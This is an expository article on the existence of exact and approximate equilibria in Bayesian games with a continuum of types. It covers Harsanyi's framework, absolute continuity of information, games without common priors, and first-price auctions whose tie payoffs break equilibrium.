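# Bayesian games with a continuum of private information: when exact and approximate equilibria exist

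## What is a Bayesian game with a continuum of types, and what counts as an approximate equilibrium?

A Bayesian game is a model of strategic choice in which at least one player knows something that another does not. Examples include most card games, sealed-bid auctions in which each bidder knows only what the object is worth to them, and price wars between firms that do not know each other's costs. John Harsanyi gave the subject its general form in the 1960s, and economists now use it to study auctions, bargaining, signalling and the provision of public goods. An equilibrium, the main solution concept, is a strategy for every player such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many possible pieces of private information. When they form a continuum, such as the real numbers between 0 and 1, some games have no equilibrium,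 and a few do not even have an approximate one.

### Harsanyi's lottery

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, started from the infinite regress of beliefs, a problem that had held the field back. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The price firm 1 should charge depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, what it thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes about firm 2's costs, and so on without end. The problem gets worse with more players, since each of n players needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones.

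Harsanyi replaced the original game with one that opens with a lottery. In the example of the two firms, nature makes four random draws. Two of them, e₁ and e₂, determine each firm's costs and financial resources, and the other two, f₁ and f₂, determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Both firms know the joint distribution of the four draws, but firm 1 sees only e₁ and f₁, and firm 2 sees only e₂ and f₂. The pair (e₁, f₁) contains all of firm 1's private information, and firm 1 forms its beliefs about firm 2 by conditioning on that pair. The players now know the rules but see only part of the opening move, a situation ordinary game theory can handle. In the 1968 sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi showed that the Nash equilibria (as defined above) of the lottery game yield equilibria of the original game, and conversely.

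### Types, states and information sets

The definition in current use, as Jacobovic, Levy and Solan (2026), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, give it, has five parts:

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- for each player i, a set Tᵢ of possible types, where a type is all of the player's private information, including the beliefs it gives the player about the others;
- a common prior P, which is one probability distribution over all combinations of types, from which every player's beliefs follow by conditioning;
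- for each player i, a finite set Aᵢ of actions;
- for each player i, a bounded payoff function Rᵢ that assigns a number to every combination of types and actions.

The sets Tᵢ may be finite, countable, an interval of real numbers, or any other space with a complete metric and a countable dense subset. Nature draws a combination of types from P, each player learns only its own type, and then all players act at once. A strategy σᵢ for player i assigns to each type in Tᵢ an action or a lottery over actions (a mixed action). A strategy profile σ consists of one strategy for each player. Player i's expected payoff is Uᵢ(σ) before the player learns its type, and Uᵢ(σ | tᵢ) once it knows that its type is tᵢ.

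Many authors work with states instead. A state is a full description of everything uncertain in the game, including what each player knows. If the types settle everything, a state is simply a list (t₁, …, tₙ). Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, divides the set of states, for each player, into information sets. Two states lie in the same information set of a player if that player cannot tell them apart, and its strategy must then prescribe the same mixed action at both. At a state ω, player i holds a belief tᵢ(ω), a probability distribution that puts all its weight on the information set containing ω. A distribution μ over states is a prior for player i if, for every event V,

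μ(V) = ∫ tᵢ(ω)(V) dμ(ω).

In words, averaging the player's beliefs over all states gives back the prior. With finitely many states, this condition amounts to the usual formula for conditional probability. With a continuum of states, an information set can have probability zero, in which case the usual formula would divide by zero. The averaging condition still determines the player's beliefs, except on a set of states of total probability zero.

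A common knowledge component is a smallest set of states that all players commonly know to contain the true state. Suppose there are five states, and player 1's information sets are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, while player 2's are {1}, {2, 3}, {4} and {5}. If the true state is 1, player 2 knows this, and player 1 knows that the state is 1 or 2. State 4 still matters, even though both players can rule it out, because player 1 has to consider what player 2 would do at state 2. There player 2 would regard state 3 as possible, and at state 3 player 1 would regard state 4 as possible. The states {1, 2, 3, 4} therefore form one component, and state 5 forms another by itself. One can solve the game on each component separately, because no player at a state inside a component gives any weight to states outside it.

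### Existence with finitely or countably many states

By Harsanyi's existence theorem, every Bayesian game with finitely many players, actions and types has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed actions. The proof treats each type of each player as a separate player, whose payoff is that type's expected payoff given its beliefs. Manea calls this the interim game in *Bayesian Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, where "interim" refers to the time after players learn their types but before they act. The interim game has finitely many players and actions, so it has a Nash equilibrium by Nash's 1950 theorem. This equilibrium assigns a mixed action to every type of every original player. The argument uses only each type's beliefs, so it works even without a common prior.

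Simon, in *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria* (2003), extended the result to countably many states, again without a common prior. He assumed that each type has bounded payoffs and finitely many actions, and that only finitely many players are involved at any one state. If the states are listed as s₁, s₂, s₃, …, then for each k, keeping only the first k states and rescaling every type's beliefs to sum to one gives a finite game, which has a Nash equilibrium. Each type's mixed actions form a compact set, and a product of compact sets is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges for all types together. The limit is an equilibrium because each type has bounded payoffs and puts all but an arbitrarily small part of its probability on finitely many states, so the effect of the omitted states on its expected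 payoffs goes to zero as k grows.

*Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) derives the countable case differently, as a corollary of general theorems for payoffs that are continuous or have only restricted kinds of discontinuities.

### Why modellers use a continuum

Although finite and countable games are well behaved, economists have two reasons to use a continuum of types. First, prices, profits, outputs, points in time and stocks of wealth are most naturally real numbers, as is a bidder's private estimate of what an oil field is worth. Second, examples with infinite type sets are often easier to analyse than examples with large finite ones, a remark Hellman cites from Roger Myerson's textbook. For instance, solving an auction with calculus is usually easier than solving the same auction with a hundred possible values.

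Players' beliefs can require a continuum of types even when every other quantity in the game is discrete. Suppose that the only uncertainty about payoffs is whether a parameter is high or low. A player's first-order belief is then the probability of "high", which can be any number between 0 and 1. Its second-order belief is a joint distribution over the parameter and the other player's first-order belief, its third-order belief is a distribution over the parameter and the other player's second-order belief, and so on. Manea's notes include the theorem of Brandenburger and Dekel (1993) that all such hierarchies, provided they contain no contradictions and the players commonly know this, together form a single "universal" type space. Hellman and Levy point out in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* that even a game between two players with two actions each may need a continuum of states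 if their beliefs about each other are rich enough.

### Why strategies have to be measurable

In Simon's countable proof, the limit is a list of mixed actions, one for each type, and with countably many types any such list is a strategy. With a continuum of types, an arbitrary list may be too irregular to compute with. Game theorists therefore require strategies to be measurable. For every action a and every number c, the types that play a with probability at most c must form an event, a set to which the prior assigns a probability.

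If strategies can be non-measurable, a player's expected payoff may be undefined. Suppose player 2 receives 1 if player 1 plays Left and 0 if player 1 plays Right. Let player 1 play Left exactly when its type falls in a set E that has no defined probability (such sets exist if one accepts the axiom of choice). Player 2's expected payoff before it learns anything would have to equal the probability of E, so it is undefined. Hellman adds that nobody can construct a non-measurable strategy explicitly, so it is hard to see how a player could follow one.

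In the games that Simon studied, however, every information set is finite, so a type's expected payoff is a finite sum and is defined even when the other players' strategies are non-measurable. Non-measurable equilibria therefore make sense from each type's viewpoint, and Simon gave a game that has many of them and no measurable one. But their existence depends on the axiom of choice, and he concluded that the existence of equilibria is "as much a philosophical issue as a mathematical one". Hellman and Levy give a good argument for requiring measurability. If a game has only non-measurable equilibria, one can add a player whose payoff is an integral over the actions of all the others. In every equilibrium of the original game, the added player's payoff is undefined, so that player has no best action and the enlarged game has no equilibrium of any kind. This seems to settle the question for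 a general theory of existence, though someone interested in one particular game with finite information sets may still find its non-measurable equilibria meaningful. Here, as in most of the literature, "an equilibrium exists" means that a measurable one does.

### Two meanings of "approximate"

In an approximate equilibrium, each player may fall short of its best possible payoff by up to a small amount ε. There are two definitions, depending on whether the shortfall is measured before or after the player learns its type. Let τᵢ be any alternative strategy for player i, and let σ₋ᵢ be the other players' strategies.

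A profile σ is an *interim ε-equilibrium* if, for every player i and every τᵢ,

Uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | tᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(σ | tᵢ) + ε for almost every type tᵢ.

It is an *ex ante ε-equilibrium* if, for every player i and every τᵢ,

Uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(σ) + ε.

The literature usually calls them the Bayesian ε-equilibrium and the Harsanyi ε-equilibrium. "Almost every" allows exceptions with total probability zero. In *Bayesian games with nested information*, an earlier version of the 2026 article, Jacobovic and Solan (2024) note that the classical interim definition allows no exceptions. They treat the two versions as equivalent when the probability space is complete, meaning that every subset of a set of probability zero counts as an event.

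To compare the definitions, let gᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ 0 be the most that type tᵢ could gain by changing its action while the others keep their strategies. The interim condition requires gᵢ(tᵢ) ≤ ε for almost every type. The ex ante condition requires only that the average of gᵢ over all types be at most ε, because a player's best plan before learning its type is to choose the best action for each type. If gᵢ is at most ε for almost every type, so is its average, so every interim ε-equilibrium is also an ex ante ε-equilibrium.

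The converse fails because an average can be small even when some of its values are large. As Simon and Tomkowicz (2018) observe in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*, a player in an ex ante ε-equilibrium may still forgo a gain of B on a set of types of probability up to ε/B. With ε = 0.01, the player could miss a gain of 1 on 1% of types, or a gain of 0.1 on 10% of types. The same bound limits how common these missed gains can be. With ε = 0.0001, the player can miss a gain of 0.01 or more on at most 1% of types.

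If there are finitely many types and each has probability at least p > 0, no type can gain more than ε/p, so every type's possible gain goes to zero as ε does. A continuum of types has no such p, so this bound doesn't apply.

### A bidder who sometimes gives up

Jacobovic and colleagues mention that it is easy to construct profiles that satisfy the ex ante condition but violate the interim one, by taking an exact equilibrium and changing it arbitrarily on a small set of types. A first-price auction is an example. Two bidders have values for an object, drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bids, like types, range over a continuum, but the two definitions still apply unchanged.

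Suppose first that both bidders bid half their value. A bidder with value v who bids b ≤ 1/2 wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b. The bidder's expected payoff is therefore 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2, where it equals v²/2. Each bidder's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so the profile is an exact equilibrium in both senses.

Now suppose bidder 1 bids zero whenever its value exceeds 0.98, and half its value otherwise. A bid of zero almost surely loses, because bidder 2's bid is positive with probability one. At each value v above 0.98, bidder 1 therefore forgoes an expected payoff of v²/2, which is between 0.48 and 0.50 and averages about 0.49. These values occur with probability 0.02, so bidder 1's average loss over all its types is only about 0.0098.

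Bidder 2's incentives have changed too, although its strategy has not. Its rival now bids zero with probability 0.02, so a positive bid b up to 0.49 wins with probability 2b + 0.02. If bidder 2 has value w, its expected payoff is (w − b)(2b + 0.02), which is highest at b = w/2 − 0.005, slightly below its current bid of w/2. Switching to this bid raises its expected payoff by exactly 0.00005 for any w from 0.01 to 0.98. Types with values below 0.01 can gain even less, and types with values above 0.98 can gain more. Because the rival never bids above 0.49, a bidder with value 1 could lower its bid from 0.50 to 0.49 and still win for certain, gaining 0.01. This is the largest gain for any type of bidder 2, and the average over all its types is about 0.00015.

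Neither bidder, then, can gain as much as 0.01 on average, so the profile is an ex ante 0.01-equilibrium. But bidder 1 with a value just below 1 could gain almost 0.5 by bidding sensibly, so the profile is not an interim ε-equilibrium for any ε below 0.5. If bidder 1 gives up only at values above 1 − δ, its average loss is roughly δ/2 and no type of bidder 2 can gain more than δ/2, but bidder 1 could still gain almost 0.5 at values just below 1, however small δ is.

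### Exact equilibrium

At ε = 0, the ex ante and interim definitions are almost equivalent. A type's largest possible gain from deviating is never negative, so if the average of these gains is zero, the gain must be zero with probability one. In an exact ex ante equilibrium, the types that could gain by deviating therefore have total probability zero. For example, bidder 1 could bid zero when its value is exactly 0.7 and half its value otherwise. Manea prefers the interim definition because the ex ante definition allows spurious equilibria of this kind.

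Simon proved, using an argument he credits to J.-F. Mertens, that one can always repair such defects in his class of games with finite information sets. The argument starts with an exact ex ante equilibrium and collects all states at which some player could gain by deviating. This set has probability zero. The next step adds every state at which some player gives positive probability to the set just collected, and this step is repeated. By the averaging formula for the prior, each round adds only a set of probability zero, and after countably many rounds the result is a union of whole common knowledge components. Each component is countable, so the countable existence theorem provides an equilibrium on it. These equilibria replace the original strategies on those components, and the original strategies remain everywhere else. The new strategies are still measurable because they differ from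 the originals only on a set of probability zero. Incentives outside this set do not change because no player there considers the states inside it possible. The result is a measurable interim equilibrium.

For positive ε this repair can fail. According to *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games* (Hellman and Levy, 2021), the two notions differ in exactly this case, when the game has uncountably many types. The repair works in the auction, where one can restore the old bids above 0.98. In general, though, the types that could gain more than ε by deviating have positive probability, and the components that contain them may cover the whole state space. Replacing the strategies on those components would then mean solving the original problem again.

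## Why does the finite existence proof break down, and which condition on information repairs it?

Nash's theorem for finite games is a special case of a theorem that also covers games with infinitely many strategies. When players have a continuum of types, their strategy sets have the properties the general theorem requires, but their expected payoffs may not be continuous, which it also requires. Whether they are continuous depends on how the players' types are related.

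### What the fixed-point argument requires

Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare derive Nash's theorem from the more general Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem. The general theorem guarantees an equilibrium if every player's strategy set is convex and compact, and every player's payoff is continuous in the whole strategy profile and quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. A set is compact if, roughly, every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. A payoff is quasi-concave if blending two strategies never yields less than the worse of the two.

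For each profile σ, let B(σ) be the set of profiles in which every player plays a best reply to σ. An equilibrium is a profile σ that belongs to B(σ). The proof establishes three properties:

- B(σ) is never empty, because a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum.
- B(σ) is convex, because payoffs are quasi-concave.
- B has a closed graph. That is, if profiles σᵏ converge to σ, and best replies τᵏ to them converge to τ, then τ is a best reply to σ. Otherwise some player could improve on τ by a positive amount against σ and, by continuity, could also improve on τᵏ against σᵏ for large k.

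A fixed-point theorem then implies that some σ belongs to B(σ). The theorem is Kakutani's if finitely many numbers describe a profile, and Fan and Glicksberg's extension if not. The conditions are easy to check in a finite game, because a mixed strategy is a finite list of probabilities and expected payoffs are sums of products of those probabilities.

### Making the strategy set compact

With a continuum of types, a strategy is a function. If there are two actions, Left and Right, this function gives the probability q(t) that type t plays Left. Any weighted average of two such functions is also a strategy, so the strategy set is convex. Whether it is compact depends on the definition of convergence.

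Let a player's type t be uniform on [0, 1], and let qₙ be the strategy of playing Left if the nth binary digit of t is 0 and Right if it is 1. For example, q₁ prescribes Left on the lower half of the interval, and q₂ prescribes Left on the first and third quarters. Any two of these strategies disagree on exactly half of all types, so no subsequence converges if closeness means prescribing nearly the same action to nearly all types.

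The strategy set becomes compact under a weaker notion of convergence. Strategies qₙ converge weakly to q if, for every event E, the integral of qₙ over E converges to the integral of q over E. When n is large, the nth digit is 0 for nearly half the types in any given interval, so the digit strategies converge weakly to the constant 1/2, which means tossing a fair coin whatever the type. *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Bayesian Games* (Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean, 2018) gives the general compactness result for any compact metric set of actions, with no assumption about how the players' types are related.

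The drawback is that a limit may look very different from the strategies that approach it. For example, the digit strategies, which never randomise, converge to a strategy that always does. This does no harm when only one player's strategy varies. Stinchcombe (2011), in *Correlated equilibrium existence for infinite games with type-dependent strategies*, points out that each player's expected payoff is continuous in the player's own strategy when the others' strategies are fixed, so a best reply always exists. Problems arise when several players' strategies vary together.

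### Two players who read the same digit

Suppose two players both see the same t, uniform on [0, 1], and each receives 1 if their actions match and 0 if they do not. If player 1 uses q and player 2 uses r, each has the expected payoff

∫ [q(t)r(t) + (1 − q(t))(1 − r(t))] dt.

If both players use qₙ, they match at every t, so the payoff is 1 for every n. In the weak limit, they toss independent fair coins and match with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the payoff drops from 1 to 1/2. The payoff formula contains the product of the two strategies, and weak convergence preserves the average of each strategy but not necessarily the average of their product. Here the average of qₙ·qₙ is 1/2 for every n, but the product of the limits is 1/4.

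In this game the coin tosses happen to be an equilibrium too, since a player facing a fair coin is indifferent. Stinchcombe gives a version, credited to Cotter and to Milgrom and Weber's *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985), in which the coin tosses are not an equilibrium. Both players receive 10 if both play Left, 2 if both play Right, and 0 otherwise. If both follow the nth digit, neither can gain by deviating at any t, and each receives 6 on average. In the limit, both toss independent coins and receive 3 on average, but either could get 5 by always playing Left. A sequence of exact equilibria thus converges to a profile that is not an equilibrium, so B does not have a closed graph and the fixed-point theorem no longer applies.

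The payoffs in both versions do not depend on t. The players use t only to coordinate, and as n grows their behaviour resembles that of two people acting on the same coin toss. Two separate strategies cannot reproduce a shared coin toss, although a correlating device could. Both versions also have obvious equilibria, such as always playing Left. The example therefore shows that the proof fails, but leaves open whether some other game of this kind has no equilibrium.

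The jump cannot occur with countably many types. If every type has positive probability, weak convergence implies that each type's mixed action converges, and the product of two convergent sequences converges to the product of their limits. This is why Simon's limit argument for countable games succeeded.

### Independent types and noisy types

If the two players instead see independent draws, t₁ and t₂, each uniform on [0, 1], the expected payoff in the matching game is QR + (1 − Q)(1 − R), where Q and R are the players' average probabilities of choosing Left. Weak convergence preserves averages, so the payoff is continuous. If both players follow the nth digit of their own type, they match half the time for every n and also in the limit.

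Continuity requires much less than independence. Suppose player 1 sees t, and player 2 sees t plus an error uniform between 0 and 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, with sums above 1 wrapping around to the bottom of the interval. The two types are almost equal. If both players follow the first digit, they match with probability 0.999. With the fifth digit the probability is 0.984, with the ninth it is 0.75, and from the tenth digit on it is exactly 0.5. The strategies converge to coin tosses as before, but the payoff reaches 1/2 before the limit, so it does not jump there.

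With a smaller error, the fall would only occur at a later digit. Expected payoffs are continuous as long as the error has some width, because sufficiently fine digits then carry no common information. With a shared signal, the players can coordinate on any digit, however fine.

### Milgrom and Weber's theorem

Milgrom and Weber found a general condition that rules out the jump. Let P be the common prior over combinations of types, and let Pᵢ be its marginal for player i, the distribution of that player's type alone. Drawing each type separately from its marginal gives the product distribution P₁ × … × Pₙ. Information is absolutely continuous if every event with probability zero under the product also has probability zero under P. Equivalently, P has a density f relative to the product:

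P(E) = ∫ over E of f(t) d(P₁ × … × Pₙ)(t) for every event E.

With independent types, f is 1 everywhere. In the example with a small error, f is 1024 where player 2's type exceeds player 1's by at most 2⁻¹⁰ (allowing for the wrap-around), and 0 elsewhere. When both players see the same t, P puts all its weight on the diagonal of the unit square, which has area zero, so no density exists. If there are finitely or countably many types, a density always exists.

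The theorem covers games with finitely many players, compact action sets and payoffs that are continuous in actions. Milgrom and Weber describe a player's behaviour by a "distributional strategy", a joint distribution over the player's types and actions whose marginal on types is Pᵢ. It gives how often each type occurs together with each action, which suits their interest in the empirical predictions of game theory. Conditioning on the type gives a rule that assigns a mixed action to each type. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean note that an equilibrium in distributional strategies exists exactly when an equilibrium in these rules does.

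The existence proof is easiest to follow with finitely many actions and bounded payoffs.

1. *Compactness.* Under weak convergence each player's strategies form a compact convex set. In terms of distributional strategies, all of them have the same marginal on types and the actions lie in a compact set, so no probability can escape in the limit.

2. *Moving the dependence into the payoffs.* Write Rᵢ(t, σ(t)) for player i's expected payoff when the types are t and every player mixes as σ prescribes. With the density, Uᵢ(σ) = ∫ Rᵢ(t, σ(t)) f(t) d(P₁ × … × Pₙ)(t). This is the expected payoff in a game with independent types, in which player i's payoff function is Rᵢ·f.

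3. *Continuity.* Suppose first that for every combination of actions, Rᵢ·f takes only finitely many values, each on a rectangle E₁ × … × Eₙ of types. The contribution of a rectangle and an action combination to Uᵢ is then a constant times a product of n numbers, one per player, namely the total probability with which types in Eⱼ play action aⱼ. Weak convergence makes each of these numbers converge, so the product converges as well. An arbitrary Rᵢ·f is not of this form, but it can be approximated in total integral by functions that are. Since probabilities never exceed 1, the approximation error is small for all strategy profiles at once. Uᵢ is therefore continuous.

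4. *Fixed point.* Expected payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy, hence quasi-concave, and the Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem yields an equilibrium.

The proof uses absolute continuity at step 2, and step 3 depends on it. With a shared signal, the diagonal can be covered by ever smaller squares, but the two players' actions can still be correlated inside each square, because digit strategies with large n alternate many times within it. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean's theorem, which allows some jumps in payoffs, uses absolute continuity in the same way. Their compactness result does not involve the joint distribution of types, while both of their lemmas on expected payoffs assume a density.

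The result is an exact ex ante equilibrium, so almost every type plays a best reply.

Milgrom and Weber prove three further theorems, on pure-strategy equilibria, pure-strategy ε-equilibria, and how the set of equilibria changes with the parameters of the game. A continuum of types can make randomising unnecessary, since a player can use some irrelevant detail of its type instead of a coin flip. But a density alone does not guarantee this. Stinchcombe cites a game by Radner and Rosenthal with dependent signals, uniformly distributed on a triangle, whose only equilibrium has the players randomising after almost every signal. He also cites a game by Khan and coauthors with independent, smoothly distributed types and actions in [0, 1], for which exact purification (replacing a mixed equilibrium with an equivalent pure one) is impossible.

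### Weaker assumptions on types, and slowly varying strategies

Balder (1988), in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, improved the theorem by working directly with rules that assign a mixed action to each type. Balder's notion of convergence tests these rules against functions that are continuous in actions but only measurable in types. The set of types can therefore be any set on which probabilities can be defined, whereas Milgrom and Weber had assumed a complete, separable metric space. According to Stinchcombe, Balder generalised essentially every aspect of Milgrom and Weber's games except their condition on information.

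Meirowitz obtained compactness differently, for games in which each type chooses a single action from a convex set. He considered only strategies that satisfy one common bound on how fast the action can change with type. The digit strategies violate every such bound because they alternate faster and faster. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, strategies that satisfy the bound have subsequences that converge uniformly over all types. Schauder's fixed-point theorem then gives an equilibrium.

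It is hard to show that best replies satisfy such a bound, and Meirowitz thought that they often would not, or that the bound would be difficult to verify. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2018), in *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games*, replace the bound with conditions on payoffs that are easier to check. Roughly, a player's expected payoff has to fall quickly enough as its action moves away from the best one, so that a small change in type cannot move the best action far. If the payoff function is strongly concave, the fall is quadratic. They mainly apply this to contests in which players spend effort to win a prize, with a positive minimum effort. The approach is useful when actions are quantities such as effort or output, but not for a choice between Left and Right, where a pure strategy that varies continuously with a type in [0, 1] has to be constant.

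### What absolute continuity of information excludes

The condition mainly excludes games in which two players both see a continuous signal, whatever other private information they have. If both can infer the value of the same continuously distributed variable, their inferences agree with probability one under the prior but with probability zero under the product of the marginals. Stinchcombe reports, from a companion paper, that expected payoffs in such games are discontinuous in the whole strategy profile for generic payoff functions (all but an exceptional class). The matching game is therefore a typical case.

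Shared signals are common in economic models. In Stinchcombe's example, firms choose quantities, and each knows its own costs and has some information about demand. The firms' information would likely overlap in input prices, technological knowledge and other market conditions. If any of these has a continuous distribution and two firms observe it exactly, Milgrom and Weber's theorem does not apply.

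One possible reply is that no two firms ever observe exactly the same real number. If each firm sees input prices with a little error of its own, and the errors have suitable densities, absolute continuity holds however small the errors are. *Dynamic Games with Noisy Informational Asymmetries* (Fabbri and Moroni, 2024) extends Milgrom and Weber's condition to games that unfold over time and proves that equilibria exist in a broad class of these games, in which each player's private information likewise includes some noise specific to that player.

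This is a good defence of the theorem when people measure or estimate things separately, but it is less convincing for a published price or index, which everyone reads without error. Adding noise and then shrinking it to zero also does not always recover an equilibrium of the original game. Simon's game has no measurable equilibrium, so even if every noisy version has one, those equilibria cannot converge to an equilibrium of the original.

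### Players without a common prior

Milgrom and Weber's condition refers to a common prior, and their proof uses that prior to average each player's payoff over that player's types. Kojevnikov and Song's *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* starts instead from each type's beliefs, which need not come from a single distribution. Their model also allows a payoff state, a variable that affects payoffs but is observed by no player.

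In their definition, beliefs are absolutely continuous if there is a product distribution ν = ν₀ × ν₁ × … × νₙ, with one factor for the payoff state and one for each player's type, such that every type of every player assigns probability zero to each event that has probability zero under ν. (Player i's beliefs are compared with ν without the factor νᵢ.) The same ν must work for all types, but it need not be any player's belief.

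If the players have a common prior, this condition implies absolute continuity of information. The converse also holds for the usual type spaces, after adjusting the beliefs of a probability-zero set of types.

An example with normal distributions shows how much more the new condition allows. Two players have real-valued types. Player i with type tᵢ believes that the other player's type is normal with mean r·tᵢ and variance σᵢ², where r lies between 0 and 1, and that the payoff state is an independent standard normal variable. All these beliefs have densities, so a product of three standard normal distributions can serve as ν for any variances σᵢ².

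A common prior, however, exists only if the variances are equal. Let f₁(t₂ | t₁) and f₂(t₁ | t₂) be the players' conditional densities. A common prior would have marginal densities φ₁ and φ₂ with f₁(t₂ | t₁)φ₁(t₁) = f₂(t₁ | t₂)φ₂(t₂), because both sides would be the joint density of the types. Taking logarithms gives

log φ₁(t₁) − log φ₂(t₂) = (t₂ − r·t₁)²/(2σ₁²) − (t₁ − r·t₂)²/(2σ₂²) + constant.

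The left side is a function of t₁ minus a function of t₂, so it has no t₁t₂ term. On the right side, the coefficient of t₁t₂ is r/σ₂² − r/σ₁², which is zero only if σ₁² = σ₂². Players who disagree about the variance therefore cannot share a prior, even though their beliefs satisfy the condition.

An equilibrium can exist despite such disagreement. In another of Kojevnikov and Song's examples, two people decide whether to pay for a public good that is worth 1 to each. Each knows their own cost and believes that the other's cost is normally distributed around it, truncated to a fixed interval, with a variance on which the two may disagree. If both variances exceed 1/4, each person's best reply is to contribute when their cost is below some cutoff. An equilibrium is a pair of cutoffs at which each person's cost equals the probability they assign to the other not contributing. Since the pair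 consists of only two numbers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that it exists.

### The surrogate game

For the general case, Kojevnikov and Song replace the original game with a surrogate game. Choose a suitable ν and let player i's payoff in the surrogate be

∫ Uᵢ(σ | tᵢ) dνᵢ(tᵢ),

the average over its types of what each type expects to receive. The weights νᵢ are arbitrary, but this does no harm, because the player's best plan is still to choose the best action for almost every type.

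Combining the beliefs of player i's types with the weights νᵢ gives a distribution with density gᵢ relative to ν. In the normal example, g₁(t₁, t₂) is the density at t₂ of a normal distribution with mean r·t₁ and variance σ₁², divided by the standard normal density at t₂. Player i's surrogate payoff equals the expected value of Rᵢ·gᵢ under ν, so the surrogate is an ordinary Bayesian game with independent types and the common prior ν. Milgrom and Weber's proof also moves the dependence between types into the payoffs, but it uses the same density f for all players, while the surrogate game gives each player a separate gᵢ because their beliefs disagree. If payoffs are continuous in actions, the surrogate game has an equilibrium by Balder's theorem.

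That equilibrium may still prescribe a poor action to a set of types that has probability zero under νᵢ. A common prior would let us ignore such a set, but without one, nothing determines which sets of types are negligible. If ν satisfies the condition on beliefs, then for any type t′ of player i, so does a distribution that shifts part of the weight of νᵢ onto t′, because every event with probability zero under the new distribution also has probability zero under the old one. A type that did not count under one choice of ν can therefore have almost all the weight under another. For this reason, Kojevnikov and Song require every type to play a best reply. They prove that a profile has this property exactly when it is an equilibrium of the surrogate game for every suitable ν. If some type t′ could gain by deviating, the deviation would be profitable in the surrogate game for a ν that puts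 enough weight on t′.

One surrogate equilibrium can be turned into a profile that is optimal for every type by switching each type that isn't already playing a best reply to one, chosen measurably. For each player i, the set of types that switch has probability zero under νᵢ. By the condition on beliefs, every type of every other player also assigns that set probability zero, so nobody else's incentives change and one round of corrections is enough. Mertens's repair, by contrast, had to replace strategies on whole common knowledge components.

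The resulting theorem covers any finite number of players with compact metrizable action sets, standard type spaces and payoffs that are continuous in actions. It does not cover shared continuous signals. If all players see the same w in [0, 1], a type that sees w is certain that the others have seen it too. The distribution ν would then have to give positive probability to every w, but a probability distribution can do so for at most countably many points. Friedenberg and Meier's version of Hellman's game without an approximate equilibrium violates the condition for a similar reason. It has uncountably many types, each certain of one combination of payoff state and opponent's type, and no two types of the same player are certain of the same combination.

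## What if payoffs jump, as they do at ties in an auction?

Milgrom and Weber's theorem requires payoffs to be continuous in actions, but auction payoffs jump at ties. If a coin toss decides a tie between two bidders, either could win for certain by bidding a penny more. Such jumps can prevent an equilibrium from existing even when types are independent, so they are a separate problem from shared signals. They do no harm in the uniform auction of the opening section, because ties there have probability zero, but they cause problems when bidders' incentives push them towards the same bid.

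### An auction without an equilibrium

*Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of a first-price auction with two bidders, whose types t₁ and t₂ are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The object is worth 5 + t₁ − 4t₂ to bidder 1 and 5 + t₂ − 4t₁ to bidder 2, so each bidder's value rises with its own type and falls four times as fast with the rival's. A fair coin breaks ties.

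Suppose both bidders always bid 3.5. The rival's type averages 1/2, so the object is worth 3 + t on average to a bidder of type t. Types below 1/2 lose money on average when they win, so they would rather bid less. Type 1 expects 0.25 from the coin toss but could get 0.5 − δ by bidding 3.5 + δ. A smaller positive δ is always better, but δ = 0 leads to the coin toss again, so type 1 has no best reply. No other common bid is an equilibrium, because type 0 would rather bid less whenever the common bid is above 3, and type 1 would rather bid more whenever it is below 4.

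To rule out other equilibria, suppose that higher types never bid less than lower types, and that both bidders have the same lowest bid, b. Even if the higher type always won, the object would be worth only 5 + 2/3 − 4/3 = 4⅓ to the winner on average, so b is at most 4⅓. If bidder 2 bid exactly b with probability zero, the lowest types of bidder 1 would bid close to b and almost never win. They would gain by raising their bids slightly, to a level that beats only rival types below 1/32, because the object is worth at least 4⅞ against such rivals.

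Both bidders must therefore bid b with positive probability, so they sometimes tie. The lowest type of bidder 1 that bids b must at least break even when it wins a tie, or it would bid less. A higher type that also bids b values the object more, so it profits from each tie it wins. That type would do better to bid slightly more and win whenever the other bidder bids b, so no equilibrium exists.

This version of the argument comes from Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2004), *Supplement to Corrigendum to "Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information"*. (The supplement prints 4⅔ instead of 4⅓, but this does not affect the argument.) They wrote it because Andreas Blume had found an error in their stronger claim that the auction has no equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that ignores types. In Blume's counterexample, bidder 1 wins every tie. Bidder 2 always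 bids 3.5, and bidder 1 bids 3.5 if its type is at least 1/2 and 3.5 − εt₁ otherwise, with ε small. Bidder 2 then wins only against types below 1/2, when the object is worth 4 + t₂ on average. If bidder 2 lowered its bid, it would save almost nothing and would lose to the lowest types of bidder 1, which is when the object is worth most.

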